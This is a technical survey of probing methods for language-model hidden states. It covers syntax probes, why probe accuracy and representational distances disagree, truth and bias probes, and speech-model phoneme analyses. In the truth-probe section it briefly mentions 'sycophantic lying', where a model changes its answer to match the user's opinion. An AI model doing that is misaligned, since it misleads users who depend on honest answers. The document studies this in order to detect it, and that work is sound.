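Errors can also be informative if they follow a pattern absent from the training trees. Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, used the structural probe to look for a distinction that dependency trees leave out, between control verbs such as "want" and raising verbs such as "seem". In "They wanted to annoy him", "they" refers to the people who both want something and would do the annoying. In "They seemed to annoy him", "they" is linked in meaning only to "annoy", which is why one can also say "It seemed that they annoyed him".

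The two sentences have identical dependency trees, but their trees differ in generative syntax, a family of theories that builds deeper trees with silent parts. Many of these theories give the clause after a control verb an extra layer, which lengthens the path from the subject to every word inside the clause. Kennedy reasoned that if the hidden states reflect this structure, the probe should predict longer distances for control verbs, even though its training trees treat both types of verb alike.

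She generated 33,120 sentences from six control verbs (wanted, expected, wished, liked, hated, promised), six raising verbs (appeared, seemed, happened, began, continued, tended), and lists of subjects, embedded verbs such as "annoy", and objects. She then trained structural probes on the Penn Treebank for two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, using each model's best layer. She excluded word pairs where the probe got the relevant edges wrong. The table shows the average predicted distances over all eight models. The last pair is a baseline that the control-raising distinction should not affect.

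| Word pair | Edges in the tree | Control | Raising | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject, embedded verb | 2 | 2.04 | 1.82 | 0.00003 |
| Subject, object | 3 | 2.98 | 2.76 | below 0.00001 |
| Subject, "to" | 3 | 2.86 | 2.74 | 0.035 |
| Embedded verb, object | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.14 |

For content words, the result matches the prediction. The distances are about a fifth of an edge longer after control verbs, and the baseline shows no difference. The pattern also holds in each model separately, except for the distance from the subject to the embedded verb in GPT-2 medium, where the difference is in the predicted direction but has a p-value of 0.08.

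The word "to" does not follow this pattern. It lies inside the same clause, below the extra layer, so its distance from the subject should also increase. But the difference was significant in only two of the eight models, RoBERTa-large and the larger Qwen2.5, and was close to zero in BERT-large. Kennedy knows of no syntactic theory that would predict this. She suggests that "to" behaves differently because it has almost no meaning of its own.

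That suggestion also points to a rival explanation, that the distances differ because the main verbs differ in meaning. If so, the effect should appear in content words and little or not at all in "to". All six control verbs describe an attitude or a promise, and most of the raising verbs do not. After "wanted", the annoying may never have happened, whereas after "began" it did. Kennedy considers the objection that her results reflect meaning and replies that syntax and meaning are hard to separate in people too, and that either explanation would show that the models encode more than a dependency tree. Her reply is reasonable, but a difference in meaning would not be evidence for the extra layer.

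The question is hard to settle with only twelve main verbs, six in each class. Each verb appears in 2,760 sentences, which vary everything except the factor under study. Kennedy's statistical model allows each verb its own average, so it does not treat the sentences as thousands of independent comparisons between the two classes. However, it cannot separate the difference between raising and control from other features that all or most of the verbs in a class share. She also concedes that the classification of some raising verbs, including "began" and "continued", is contentious.

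The very small p-values depend on assumptions about how verbs vary. A two-sided permutation test that shuffled the verbs' labels could not give a p-value below 2/924, or about 0.002, without more verbs, because there are only 924 ways to divide twelve verbs into two labelled groups of six.

Kennedy reports early results from another construction, in which the distance between "what" and the embedded verb grew with the size of the embedded clause. Her examples are "What did she see him eat", "What did she expect him to eat" and "What did she think he ate". The main verb changes too, so the same objection applies. A stricter test could use verbs that can be either control or raising verbs, such as "threaten", which is a control verb in "The manager threatened to close the shop" and a raising verb in "The storm threatened to close the shop". The verb would then stay the same, but the subject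 would have to change.

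## Why accuracy and distance can disagree

A structural probe can recover a syntax tree that is not apparent from the raw distances between representations. An ordinary linear probe can likewise disagree with the distances about a two-valued property such as grammatical number. In the simplest case, the formula for the best linear probe's accuracy does not include the Euclidean distance between the classes.

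### The accuracy formula

Suppose that singular and plural nouns are equally frequent, that the hidden states of each class follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, and that both distributions have the same covariance matrix $S$. Write $\boldsymbol\delta$ for the difference between the two class averages. A linear probe reduces each hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ to a single score, $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}$. The average scores of the two classes are $\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol\delta$ apart, and within each class the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\mathbf{w}^\top S\mathbf{w}}$. The best threshold lies halfway between the two averages, so the probe gets a noun wrong when its score strays more than half the gap in the wrong direction. This gives

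$$\text{accuracy}(\mathbf{w}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol\delta}{2\sqrt{\mathbf{w}^\top S\,\mathbf{w}}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the standard normal distribution function, the share of a normal distribution that lies below $x$ standard deviations above its average.

The fraction is large when $\mathbf{w}$ points along the gap between the classes, and small when $\mathbf{w}$ includes directions in which nouns of the same class vary a lot. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best compromise is $\mathbf{w} = S^{-1}\boldsymbol\delta$. Substituting it gives

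$$\text{best accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right), \qquad m = \sqrt{\boldsymbol\delta^\top S^{-1}\boldsymbol\delta}$$

which depends only on $m$, the Mahalanobis distance between the class averages. An $m$ of 1 allows 69.1% accuracy, 2 allows 84.1% and 4 allows 97.7%. Under these assumptions a non-linear probe cannot do better.

Stretching the space shows why $m$ does not depend on Euclidean distance. If every value in one dimension becomes ten times as large, the gap and the scatter in that dimension both grow tenfold. A probe can compensate by using a weight one tenth the size, so $m$ stays the same. But that dimension now contributes a hundred times as much to every squared Euclidean distance.

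### A narrow gap and a wide scatter

In a hypothetical model, the hidden states have 100 independent dimensions. The averages for singular and plural nouns differ by 1 in the first dimension, where the standard deviation within each group is 0.25. In the other 99 dimensions, the averages are equal and the standard deviation within each group is 1. Then $m = 1/0.25 = 4$, and the best linear probe is right 97.7% of the time.

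The squared distance between two nouns of the same number is on average twice the sum of the variances, $2\,(0.25^2 + 99) = 198.125$. For a singular and a plural noun, the gap adds $1^2$, giving 199.125. The root-mean-square distances are therefore 14.08 for pairs with the same number and 14.11 for pairs with different numbers. A random same-number pair is closer together than a random different-number pair only about 51% of the time, and an RSA for number would give a correlation of about 0.02. Multiplying the first dimension by ten would change the two distances to 14.51 and 17.62 without making number easier or harder to decode with a linear probe.

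A second model has a single dimension, in which the class averages differ by 3 and the standard deviation within each class is 6. The centroids are three times as far apart as in the first model, but $m$ is only 0.5, and the best accuracy is 59.9%.

The second model still ranks higher, now by a factor of 25, if we correct the centroid distance for overall scatter. Dividing the squared distance by the trace of the within-class covariance gives $1/99.06 = 0.01$ for the first model and $9/36 = 0.25$ for the second. The trace adds up the variance in every dimension, including the 99 to which the probe can give zero weight.

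*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives an example of the first kind from a large model, Llama-3.3-70B. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes to tell true statements from false ones in the model's hidden states, and each probe scored an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on. But when they plotted the hidden states along the directions with the most variance, true and false statements were mixed together. They conclude that truth lies in directions with less variance. Someone who looked only at the plot might think the model does not distinguish true from false statements.

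### Layouts, ceilings and small samples

The formula assumes that each class forms a single cloud. Suppose instead that a verb's hidden state has the subject's number in one dimension and the verb's number in another, with 0 for singular and 1 for plural. The property of interest is whether the two agree. Verbs that agree with their subjects are at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and verbs that do not are at (0, 1) and (1, 0). This layout is called exclusive-or because disagreement means exactly one of the two is plural.

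If all four corners are equally common, both centroids lie at (0.5, 0.5), so the distance between them is zero. Logistic regression learns weights of zero and gets 50% accuracy. A straight boundary could reach 75% by cutting off one corner, and an MLP can classify every verb correctly. Distances are no more reliable in this layout, because the result depends on whether they are squared. Two verbs from the same class are either at the same corner or at opposite corners, so their squared distance averages 1, the same as for two verbs from different classes. Without squaring, the averages are 0.71 and 1, and an RSA would detect a property that logistic regression misses.

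Distance can also keep growing after accuracy has almost reached 100%. An $m$ of 8 already allows 99.997% accuracy, so accuracy on an ordinary test set would not separate it from an $m$ of 40. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) used pairs of sentences that differ only in a demographic marker, such as "man" and "woman", and trained probes to identify the group from the sentence's average hidden state. They tested six models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on markers of gender, race, religion and age. They measured AUROC, which compares the scores of two random items and therefore equals $\Phi(m/\sqrt{2})$ in the Gaussian case. All 24 combinations of model and marker had an AUROC of 1.000, but the estimates of $m$ ranged from 8.3 to 39.8.

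Hai and Li's sentences came from templates, which limits how much the hidden states within a group can vary and so makes $m$ large. When a language model paraphrased the sentences, $m$ for gender in Qwen fell by two thirds, from 8.3 to 2.8, while the AUROC fell by less than 0.02, to 0.984.

With few items, the two measurements err in opposite directions. Take 2,048 dimensions, each with a variance of 1, and class averages that are 4 apart. The best possible accuracy is again 97.7%. With 20 nouns per class, sampling error adds about 204.8 to the squared distance between the centroids, as the section on distances calculated, so they appear to be about 14.9 apart instead of 4. The same error turns a probe's weights away from the right direction. A probe that assigns each new noun to the nearer of the two sample centroids would have an accuracy of roughly

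$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{16}{2\sqrt{16 + 204.8}}\right) = \Phi(0.54) \approx 70\%$$

The classes would seem nearly four times as far apart as they are, while the probe would make more than ten times the minimum possible number of errors.

Replacing the Euclidean distance with the Mahalanobis distance does not remove this error. In simulations with 300 items, 768 dimensions and no difference between the classes, Hai and Li's ordinary estimate of $m$ was 3.24. The accuracy formula would convert this to 94.7%, although no probe can tell these classes apart. Cross-validation reduced the estimate to 0.50.

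### Four combinations of results

Each combination of high or low probe accuracy with high or low separation has several possible explanations. In the table, "separation" means how clearly the raw distances group items by the property.

| Probe accuracy | Separation | Explanations that remain open |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The property accounts for much of the variation in the hidden states, or something else that varies with the property produces both results |
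| High | Low | The property lies in directions with little variance, a few dominant dimensions swamp the distances, or the probe has memorised individual words |
| Low | High | The class averages are far apart but the items scatter even more widely, the classes form clusters that no flat boundary separates, sampling error has inflated the centroid distance, or the probe had too little training data |
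| Low | Low | The hidden states do not contain the property, they contain it in a form that neither method detects, or few of the test items carry any information about it |

When a probe's accuracy is high but separation is low, a control task can show how much of that accuracy the probe could have achieved by memorising words. If memorisation doesn't explain the high accuracy, a cross-validated Mahalanobis distance should be clearly above zero even though the Euclidean distances barely differ.

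When accuracy is low but separation is high, more training data would raise the accuracy of a probe that had too little, and an MLP could find a curved boundary. Neither would help much in the one-dimensional example, because the two classes overlap so much that no classifier can exceed 59.9% accuracy.

Low results on both measurements are the hardest to interpret. In the agreement example, logistic regression and centroid distance both fail to detect a property that an MLP can decode perfectly. Both depend on the class averages, so a low result on one adds little to a low result on the other.

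### Two features of equal use and unequal size

The model with 100 dimensions was a made-up example, but trained networks can develop a similar imbalance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two unrelated features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. By the end of training, the networks output both features perfectly on new lists.

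The researchers examined the last layer before the output. The network computes each answer as a weighted sum of that layer, so the output layer is in effect a perfect linear probe for both features. To measure how strongly the layer represented each feature, they predicted the hidden states from the feature's value and recorded the share of variance explained, $R^2$. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) later discussed these experiments in *Representation biases* and put the share at over 50% for the easy feature and only about 5% for the hard one.

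These shares translate directly into distances. For a feature with two equally common values,

$$\frac{\text{mean squared distance between items that differ in the feature}}{\text{mean squared distance between items that share it}} = \frac{1+R^2}{1-R^2}$$

The ratio is 3 at 50% and about 1.1 at 5%. In root-mean-square terms, items that differ in the easy feature are 73% farther apart than items that share it, compared with 5% for the hard feature. The easy feature would therefore score much higher in an RSA, although both features can be decoded perfectly.

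The researchers used RSA to compare networks. A network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Some networks trained on hard features even looked more similar to networks that computed easy features from the same inputs than to other networks trained on the same hard features.

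They found two causes, the first of which is the order of learning. A linear probe could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, and the networks learned that feature almost immediately. The easy feature's share of the variance then kept growing while the networks learned the hard feature. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

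The other cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can compute exclusive-or as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods have different intermediate steps, which leave different patterns in the hidden states. A regression on the final answer misses the variance from these steps. The gap disappeared when the researchers counted all the variance related to the hard feature's inputs and also trained the network on that feature first, but it remained when they made only one of these changes.

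The network's representation of the hard feature affected its answers. For each feature, the researchers took the difference between the hidden states predicted with and without it, then shifted the network's hidden states by multiples of that difference in either direction. This reversed the network's answer about that feature for every item, and only very large shifts also changed its answers about the other feature. Reversing the answers took smaller shifts for the hard feature than for the easy one, as expected if the hard feature's two values lie closer together.

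The harder feature sometimes takes up more of the variance in a network's representations. In image networks with residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input, shape took up more variance than colour in pictures of single objects, even though the networks learned colour first. In small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, the hard feature also took up slightly more variance than the easy one.

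In transformers trained to answer questions about English sentences, a noun's identity explained much more of the variance in representations near the output than whether it was singular or plural. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the number of possible answers also matters, since a noun can be any of many words but can only be singular or plural. In a model like this, an RSA for grammatical number could give a weak result even if the model always reported number correctly.

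Rare features also explained less variance than common ones, but this is partly due to how variance is calculated. Suppose the averages for "present" and "absent" are the same distance apart for two features. A feature present in 10% of items then explains variance equal to $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ times the squared distance, compared with 0.25 times for a feature present in half of them. The rare feature would explain just over a third as much variance even if the network separated "present" from "absent" equally well for both features.

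A difference in variance is arguably a real property of the network rather than a bias. Lampinen and colleagues are sympathetic to this view, and their earlier experiments support it. When they trained new classifiers on the hidden states to predict a label that both features predicted well, the classifiers relied more on the easy feature. Variance therefore affects which features later learning uses, but it was a poor guide to which features the original network needed, because the network had to report both.

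Choosing another distance may not solve the problem. Cosine distance gave qualitatively similar results in the comparison of networks. Weighting all directions equally would create a different distortion, because directions that don't affect a network's answers would count as much as those that do. In a network with two outputs, at most two directions affect the answers.

### Average agreement across many tasks

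Some similarity measures nevertheless have an exact interpretation in terms of decoding. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proves this for several measures, including centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA is closely related to RSA, but it compares how two models represent the same items using tables of dot products between hidden states instead of tables of distances.

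Let $X$ be the matrix of one model's hidden states for $M$ items, with one row per item, and let $Y$ be the same for the other model. We subtract the average from every column. A decoding task is a list $\mathbf{z}$ with one target number per item, such as +1 for each plural noun and −1 for each singular one. Each model's readout for an item is a weighted sum of the item's hidden state. We choose the weights so that the readout best matches the targets, subject to a penalty on large weights. With the penalty that corresponds to CKA, the weights for the first model are proportional to $X^\top\mathbf{z}$, and the readout is $K_X\mathbf{z}$, where $K_X$ is proportional to the table of dot products $XX^\top$.

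The two models agree on the task to the extent that their readouts have a large dot product, $\mathbf{z}^\top K_X K_Y\,\mathbf{z}$. Averaging this over random tasks in which the targets for different items are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1 gives $\text{Tr}(K_X K_Y)$. Dividing by the same quantity for each model compared with itself puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\text{Tr}(K_X K_Y)}{\sqrt{\text{Tr}(K_X K_X)\,\text{Tr}(K_Y K_Y)}}$$

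Since CKA is an average, it can be high even if the models differ completely on one task. In the RSA example, the two forms of a noun are 3 apart and different nouns of the same number are 4 apart, so the model separates singular from plural perfectly. Its CKA with a second model that lacks the number dimension is still 0.87, because both distinguish the nouns in the same way, and the noun accounts for more of the variance than number does. If the two forms of a noun were 1 apart instead of 3, the CKA would be 0.998.

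Harvey and colleagues also show how to find the tasks on which two models agree most and least. For tasks of a fixed size, the highest and lowest agreement are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $\tfrac12(K_XK_Y + K_YK_X)$. These two values would show how much agreement varies between tasks, which a single CKA value does not show.

The readout in CKA also differs from a standard linear probe because its weights do not account for how much the nouns vary along each direction. For telling plural from singular, with equal numbers of each, the weights $X^\top\mathbf{z}$ are proportional to the difference between the two centroids. If the labels serve as the second model, CKA is proportional to the squared distance between the centroids divided by a measure of the overall variance. In the 100-dimensional example, the CKA between hidden states and labels is only about 0.025, although the best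 linear probe is 97.7% accurate.

Penalising the variance of the readout instead of the size of the weights gives a measure based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which in effect whitens the hidden states first. This measure no longer depends on the size of the dimension for grammatical number. For the two models of four nouns, it is 0.71 whether "dog" and "dogs" are 3 apart or 1 apart. However, it is still an average over tasks, so it does not show that grammatical number is the task on which the models disagree.

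### Comparing the directions of two probes

Covariance also matters when comparing probes. Ying and colleagues studied why a truth probe trained on one kind of statement transfers to some kinds but not others. They covered definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, as well as cases where a model changed its answer to match the user's opinion, which they call sycophantic lying. The cosine between two probes' weight vectors was close to zero for most pairs, whether the probe transferred almost perfectly, as from definitions to empirical facts (AUROC 0.99), or poorly, as from sycophancy to definitions (0.60).

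They therefore used a Mahalanobis cosine:

$$\cos_\Sigma(\mathbf{w}_A,\mathbf{w}_B) = \frac{\mathbf{w}_A^\top \Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_B}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_A^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_A}\,\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_B^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the test data, including the differences between true and false statements. The formula multiplies by the covariance, whereas the Mahalanobis distance divides by it, because the formula compares probe weights rather than hidden states. A large weight has little effect on a probe's scores if the hidden states barely vary in that direction. The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test items. Llama's hidden states have 8,192 dimensions, but Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively varied along fewer than 200, so the ordinary cosine depended mostly on weights that made no practical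 difference to the scores.

On the real probes, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five artificial distributions, some of them far from Gaussian, $R^2$ was between 0.957 and 0.999 for the Mahalanobis cosine and between 0.012 and 0.553 for the ordinary cosine.

They left the nearly straight-line relationship between the Mahalanobis cosine and AUROC as an open question. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) has since offered a closed-form explanation, and the Gaussian case shows how such a relationship can arise. Let $r$ be the gap between true and false statements along the transferred probe's direction, in within-class standard deviations, and let the other probe be the best one for the test data, with a gap of $m$. For equally frequent classes,

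$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad \cos_\Sigma = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+4}}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{m^2+4}}{m}$$

As $r$ grows, the cosine and the AUROC both rise steeply at first and then level off at a similar rate, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line. With $m = 4$, cosines of 0.50 and 0.79 correspond to AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.92. A straight line between chance and the best possible score would give AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.89 at the same cosines.

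The Mahalanobis cosine helps explain transfer but is less useful for predicting it. Computing the cosine requires training a second probe on labelled examples from the new dataset, and a researcher who has those examples can test the first probe on them directly.

### When linear bias probes fail

A probe can also fail because few of the test items contain the information it needs. Hai and Li developed their theory for this situation. In a test for gender bias, for example, a probe may score perfectly on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", but poorly on ordinary text, where many sentences do not mention gender. The model's hidden states for the sentences that do mention gender have not changed, but the low score could be misread as evidence that the model barely encodes gender.

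Their theory assumes that a share $\alpha$ of the sentences, called the purity, contains a marker. The others have random labels and hidden states centred halfway between the two groups. The best possible AUROC is then

$$\alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt2}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{2\sqrt2}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

The three terms cover pairs in which both sentences, one sentence or neither has a marker. If $m$ is large, a probe correctly ranks every pair with at least one marker and is right on half of the rest. With 30% purity, 51% of pairs have at least one marker, so the limit on accuracy is 0.51 + 0.49/2 = 0.755, however far apart the two groups are. An MLP has the same limit, because the unmarked sentences contain nothing it could use to rank them.

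In the six models, probes trained on 300 sentences with 30% purity scored between 0.67 and 0.73. Hai and Li attribute the shortfall to the limited training data. This would also explain why $m$, measured on fully marked sentences, correlated with the scores at 0.85 across the 24 combinations even though the theoretical limit was almost the same for all of them. A probe can presumably find a good direction from fewer examples when $m$ is larger. The Mahalanobis distance was thus informative about how hard the mixed task was in a way that the perfect scores on marked sentences were not.

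Low purity also makes it hard to show that a probe has found anything. Suppose the groups are well separated and the probe is tested on 300 held-out sentences at the 5% significance level. At least 5% to 6% of the sentences must then contain a marker for even the best probe to have a 50% chance of a significant result. Below that threshold, Hai and Li recommend calling the test underpowered rather than concluding that the model is unbiased.

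The theory also covers hidden states that lie on a curved surface. On a sphere, the straight-line distance between two groups cannot exceed the diameter, which limits how well a linear probe can separate them if each group is widely scattered. Simulations matched the formula closely, and non-linear probes did not recover the lost accuracy in simulations with noise in every direction. Hai and Li did not test this limit on language models.

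Their prediction about sample size is harder to confirm. The theory sets an upper bound on the gap between training and test performance. This bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of sentences, so doubling the data should reduce it by about 29%. In the models, doubling the data reduced the gap by only about 4% to 8%. Hai and Li point out that the bound assumes a fixed limit on the size of the weights, which their standard probes did not have. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, the gap shrank by 18% to 23% with each doubling.

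## Studies that took both measurements on the same hidden states

The accuracy formula shows that probe accuracy and distance can disagree, but not how often they do in real models. Finding out requires studies that measure both on the same hidden states. Results so far are mixed, and some of the disagreements may come from how researchers calculated the distances rather than from the models.

### Phonemes in trained and untrained speech models

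Chrupała and colleagues compared the two methods on three models of spoken English. A transformer and a recurrent network transcribed speech, and another recurrent network matched spoken captions to photographs. They analysed hidden states for single frames, which cover a few milliseconds of sound, and for whole utterances. To represent an utterance, they combined its hidden states over time, in the simplest version by averaging them.

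| | Single frames | Whole utterances |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Predicts the phoneme that the frame belongs to | Predicts which phonemes occur in the utterance |
| RSA | Correlates the cosine similarity of two frames with whether they share a phoneme | Correlates the similarity of two utterances with the similarity of their phoneme sequences |

The similarity of two phoneme sequences is calculated by counting the phonemes that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other, dividing that count by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. "Cat" and "cats" differ by one phoneme out of four, so their similarity is 0.75.

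Chrupała and colleagues repeated every analysis on copies of the models with random weights, which shows how much of a score comes from the sound and the architecture alone. For whole utterances, both methods gave clearly higher scores for the trained models than for the untrained ones, and the difference first appeared in the early recurrent layers.

The probe and representational similarity analysis (RSA) disagreed on single frames. In the transformer, the probe showed a strong effect of training, while RSA gave weak correlations that barely differed between the trained and random versions. In the recurrent networks, even the probe scored only a little higher after training. Chrupała and colleagues point out that they would have concluded from this probe alone that training had little effect on how the recurrent networks encode phonemes.

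A recurrent layer with random weights can make phonemes easier to decode. It computes its output at each moment from the layer below and from its own previous output, so it mixes in sound from the preceding moments. It also recombines the acoustic features, which can give a linear probe more useful combinations. Phonemes therefore became easier to decode in the higher layers of the random recurrent networks. A random transformer layer mixes all moments of the utterance at once, and in the random transformers decoding accuracy stayed flat across layers. If the researchers had compared the trained recurrent networks only with their acoustic input, they would have attributed to training a gain that the architecture produces by itself.

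In the baseline for whole utterances, averaging over time brings the hidden states of a random recurrent network close to zero, which makes them uninformative, according to Chrupała and colleagues. Part of the large gap between trained and untrained models at this scale may therefore come from a weak baseline. The two methods also agree less closely than they seem to, because the probe only detects which phonemes occur, while RSA is also sensitive to their order.

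For the model that matched captions to photographs, there was another possible explanation of a high RSA score. Similar photographs tend to have similar captions, and therefore similar phoneme sequences. Chrupała and colleagues tested this with the coefficient of partial determination:

$$R^2_{\text{partial}} = \frac{e_{Z} - e_{X+Z}}{e_{Z}}$$

Here $e_Z$ is the squared error when a regression predicts phoneme similarity from image similarity alone, and $e_{X+Z}$ is the error when it also uses the similarity of the hidden states. In the top recurrent layers, adding hidden-state similarity still improved the prediction substantially, so image similarity does not fully explain the result.

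### Why frame-level RSA was weak

Chrupała and colleagues suggest that the weak frame-level correlations may reflect range restriction. Two random frames rarely belong to the same phoneme, and a variable that is almost always zero cannot correlate strongly with anything that varies smoothly. Let $p$ be the share of pairs with the same phoneme, and let $g$ be how much more similar these pairs are on average than other pairs, measured in standard deviations within each group. Then

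$$r = \frac{g\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{1 + g^2\,p(1-p)}}$$

With 40 equally common phonemes, the proportion of pairs that share a phoneme, $p$, is 0.025. If the average similarity of these pairs is one standard deviation higher than that of different-phoneme pairs, the correlation is only 0.15, compared with 0.45 if half the pairs shared a phoneme. If the similarities follow a normal distribution, the correlation cannot exceed 0.37 when $p$ is 0.025, even if every same-phoneme pair is more similar than every different-phoneme pair.

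However, range restriction does not fully explain the results, because it reduces small correlations by about the same proportion in trained and random models. It would make a difference between them harder to see but would not remove it. The cosine similarities in the trained transformer may also depend mostly on things other than the phoneme, such as the speaker or neighbouring sounds, which a probe can learn to ignore. Sampling equal numbers of same-phoneme and different-phoneme pairs would help separate the two explanations.

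### Gaps between clusters of words

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, looked for a geometric measure that would predict how well a good probe could perform. They were dissatisfied with probes partly because the results were unstable. On one task, the same MLP's accuracy varied by up to 7.9 points across ten training runs that differed only in their random starting weights.

Their method groups the training examples into clusters:

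1. Make every example its own cluster.
2. Merge the two clusters with the same label whose centroids are closest.
3. Check whether the merged cluster's convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all its points, overlaps the hull of a cluster with another label. If it does, undo the merge and do not try that pair again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no more clusters can merge.

Two hulls are separate exactly when a flat boundary can divide their points. The program therefore checks for overlap by searching for weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$ such that $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b$ is at least 1 for every point in one cluster and at most −1 for every point in the other.

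If the method ends with one cluster per label, flat boundaries can separate every pair of labels. For part-of-speech tagging, with 17 labels and 16,860 training examples, the method produced exactly 17 clusters in BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-base and ELMo, but 1,487 in RoBERTa-large. Zhou and Srikumar conclude that RoBERTa-large, unlike the others, needs a non-linear classifier.

The difference is smaller than these counts suggest. A linear classifier got only about five of RoBERTa-large's training examples wrong (99.97% accuracy). Apparently, a few misplaced points can prevent many clusters from merging. The best classifier on RoBERTa-large's representations reached 94.25% accuracy on test data, slightly higher than on BERT-base's (94.11%) and much higher than on BERT-large's (89.54%). The number of clusters was therefore a poor guide to how well a probe would generalise.

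Finding one cluster per label can also be weak evidence. On another task, classifying the role of a preposition, all five models reached the minimum of 46 clusters, one for each label. The task had 4,282 training examples, or about 93 per label, so two labels of average size have 186 examples between them. BERT-base's hidden states have 768 dimensions, so a flat boundary could separate these 186 examples even if the labels were random.

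Zhou and Srikumar then measured the gaps between clusters with different labels and compared the smallest gap with the accuracy of the best of 21 classifiers. Across BERT-base's layers, both measures rose and then fell on all five tasks. The table shows the results for the last layer when they fine-tuned the model (trained it further on the task).

| Task | Training examples | Smallest gap, before and after | Best accuracy (%), before and after |
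|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition role | 4,282 | 0.778, 4.231 | 77.51, 81.62 |
| Preposition function | 4,282 | 0.333, 2.686 | 86.13, 88.40 |
| Part of speech | 16,860 | 0.301, 0.770 | 93.59, 95.95 |
| Semantic relation | 8,000 | 0.421, 4.734 | 86.85, 90.03 |
| Dependency relation | 42,081 | 0.345, 1.075 | 91.52, 94.82 |

Fine-tuning increased both probe accuracy and the gap between clusters on every task. For semantic relations, the gap grew elevenfold while accuracy rose by 3.2 points. The gaps depend on the scale of the hidden states, which fine-tuning may change. Before fine-tuning, however, preposition role had the widest gap and the lowest accuracy, while part of speech had the narrowest gap and the highest accuracy. Differences in the amount of data may be one reason, since adding an example to a cluster can enlarge its hull but never shrink it.

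The best classifier's mistakes also mostly involved labels that were close together. When Zhou and Srikumar divided the pairs of labels into three groups by distance, the closest group accounted for between 93% and 99.97% of the mistakes. This is weaker evidence for dependency relations, because that group contained 928 of the 1,081 pairs. For semantic relations, it contained only 20 of the 45 pairs but accounted for 93% of the mistakes. Rare labels may account for part of the pattern. They have few examples, so their hulls are small and tend to be far from the others, and the classifier has few chances to make a mistake on them.

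Zhou and Srikumar also gave each test example the label of its nearest cluster. The accuracy was within two points of the best classifier's for part of speech in all five models, but five to nine points lower for semantic relations. The values in their results table give correlations between the two accuracies across models of 0.88 to 0.99 on four tasks but only 0.54 on semantic relations, although they describe the correlation as high on every task.

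Zhou and Srikumar measured the gap between two clusters by fitting a support vector machine, a linear classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest points on each side. Some agreement between gaps and probe accuracy is therefore built into the method, and their distances are less independent of probing than those in RSA.

### A distance that grows while accuracy falls

Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) found a sharper disagreement. They ran 20 conventional sentences, such as "the dog is outside", and 20 idiomatic ones, such as "bite the bullet", through Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B-PT, which have about a billion parameters each. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states of a sentence's tokens into one vector.

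They kept only 15 dimensions of these vectors at each layer. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which the sentences vary most, and selected the dimensions with the largest weights in those directions. They then trained a logistic regression on the 15 values to distinguish the two kinds of sentence, and measured the Euclidean distance between the two centroids in the same 15 dimensions.

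In Llama, the two measurements broadly agreed. Accuracy rose steeply and peaked at 0.975 (39 of the 40 sentences) between layers 12 and 16. The distance also rose steeply in the early layers and was largest at the last layer. In Gemma, accuracy was highest on the input vectors, at 0.85, and then declined, with some recoveries, to near chance at the last layer, while the distance kept growing until layer 25, the second to last, and then dropped sharply.

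Bollepally and colleagues suggest that Gemma's deeper layers may still encode the category, but in a form that a linear probe cannot access. That is possible, but the distances are weak evidence for it. Raw Euclidean distances grow with the length of the hidden-state vectors, which usually increases with depth, and the study includes no lengths for Gemma.

Vector length could also explain the drop in distance at the last layer. The standard Hugging Face software rescales each of the last layer's hidden states in a final normalisation step before returning them. If Bollepally and colleagues used this output, the distance could have dropped without any change in how well the categories were separated.

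Averaging only 20 sentences per class also inflates the centroid distance. In 15 dimensions with equal variance, two samples of that size from the same population would have centroids about 1.2 standard deviations apart, and this spurious distance grows with the length of the vectors. If the 15 dimensions contained no information about the category, one would therefore still expect a large distance, with near-chance accuracy.

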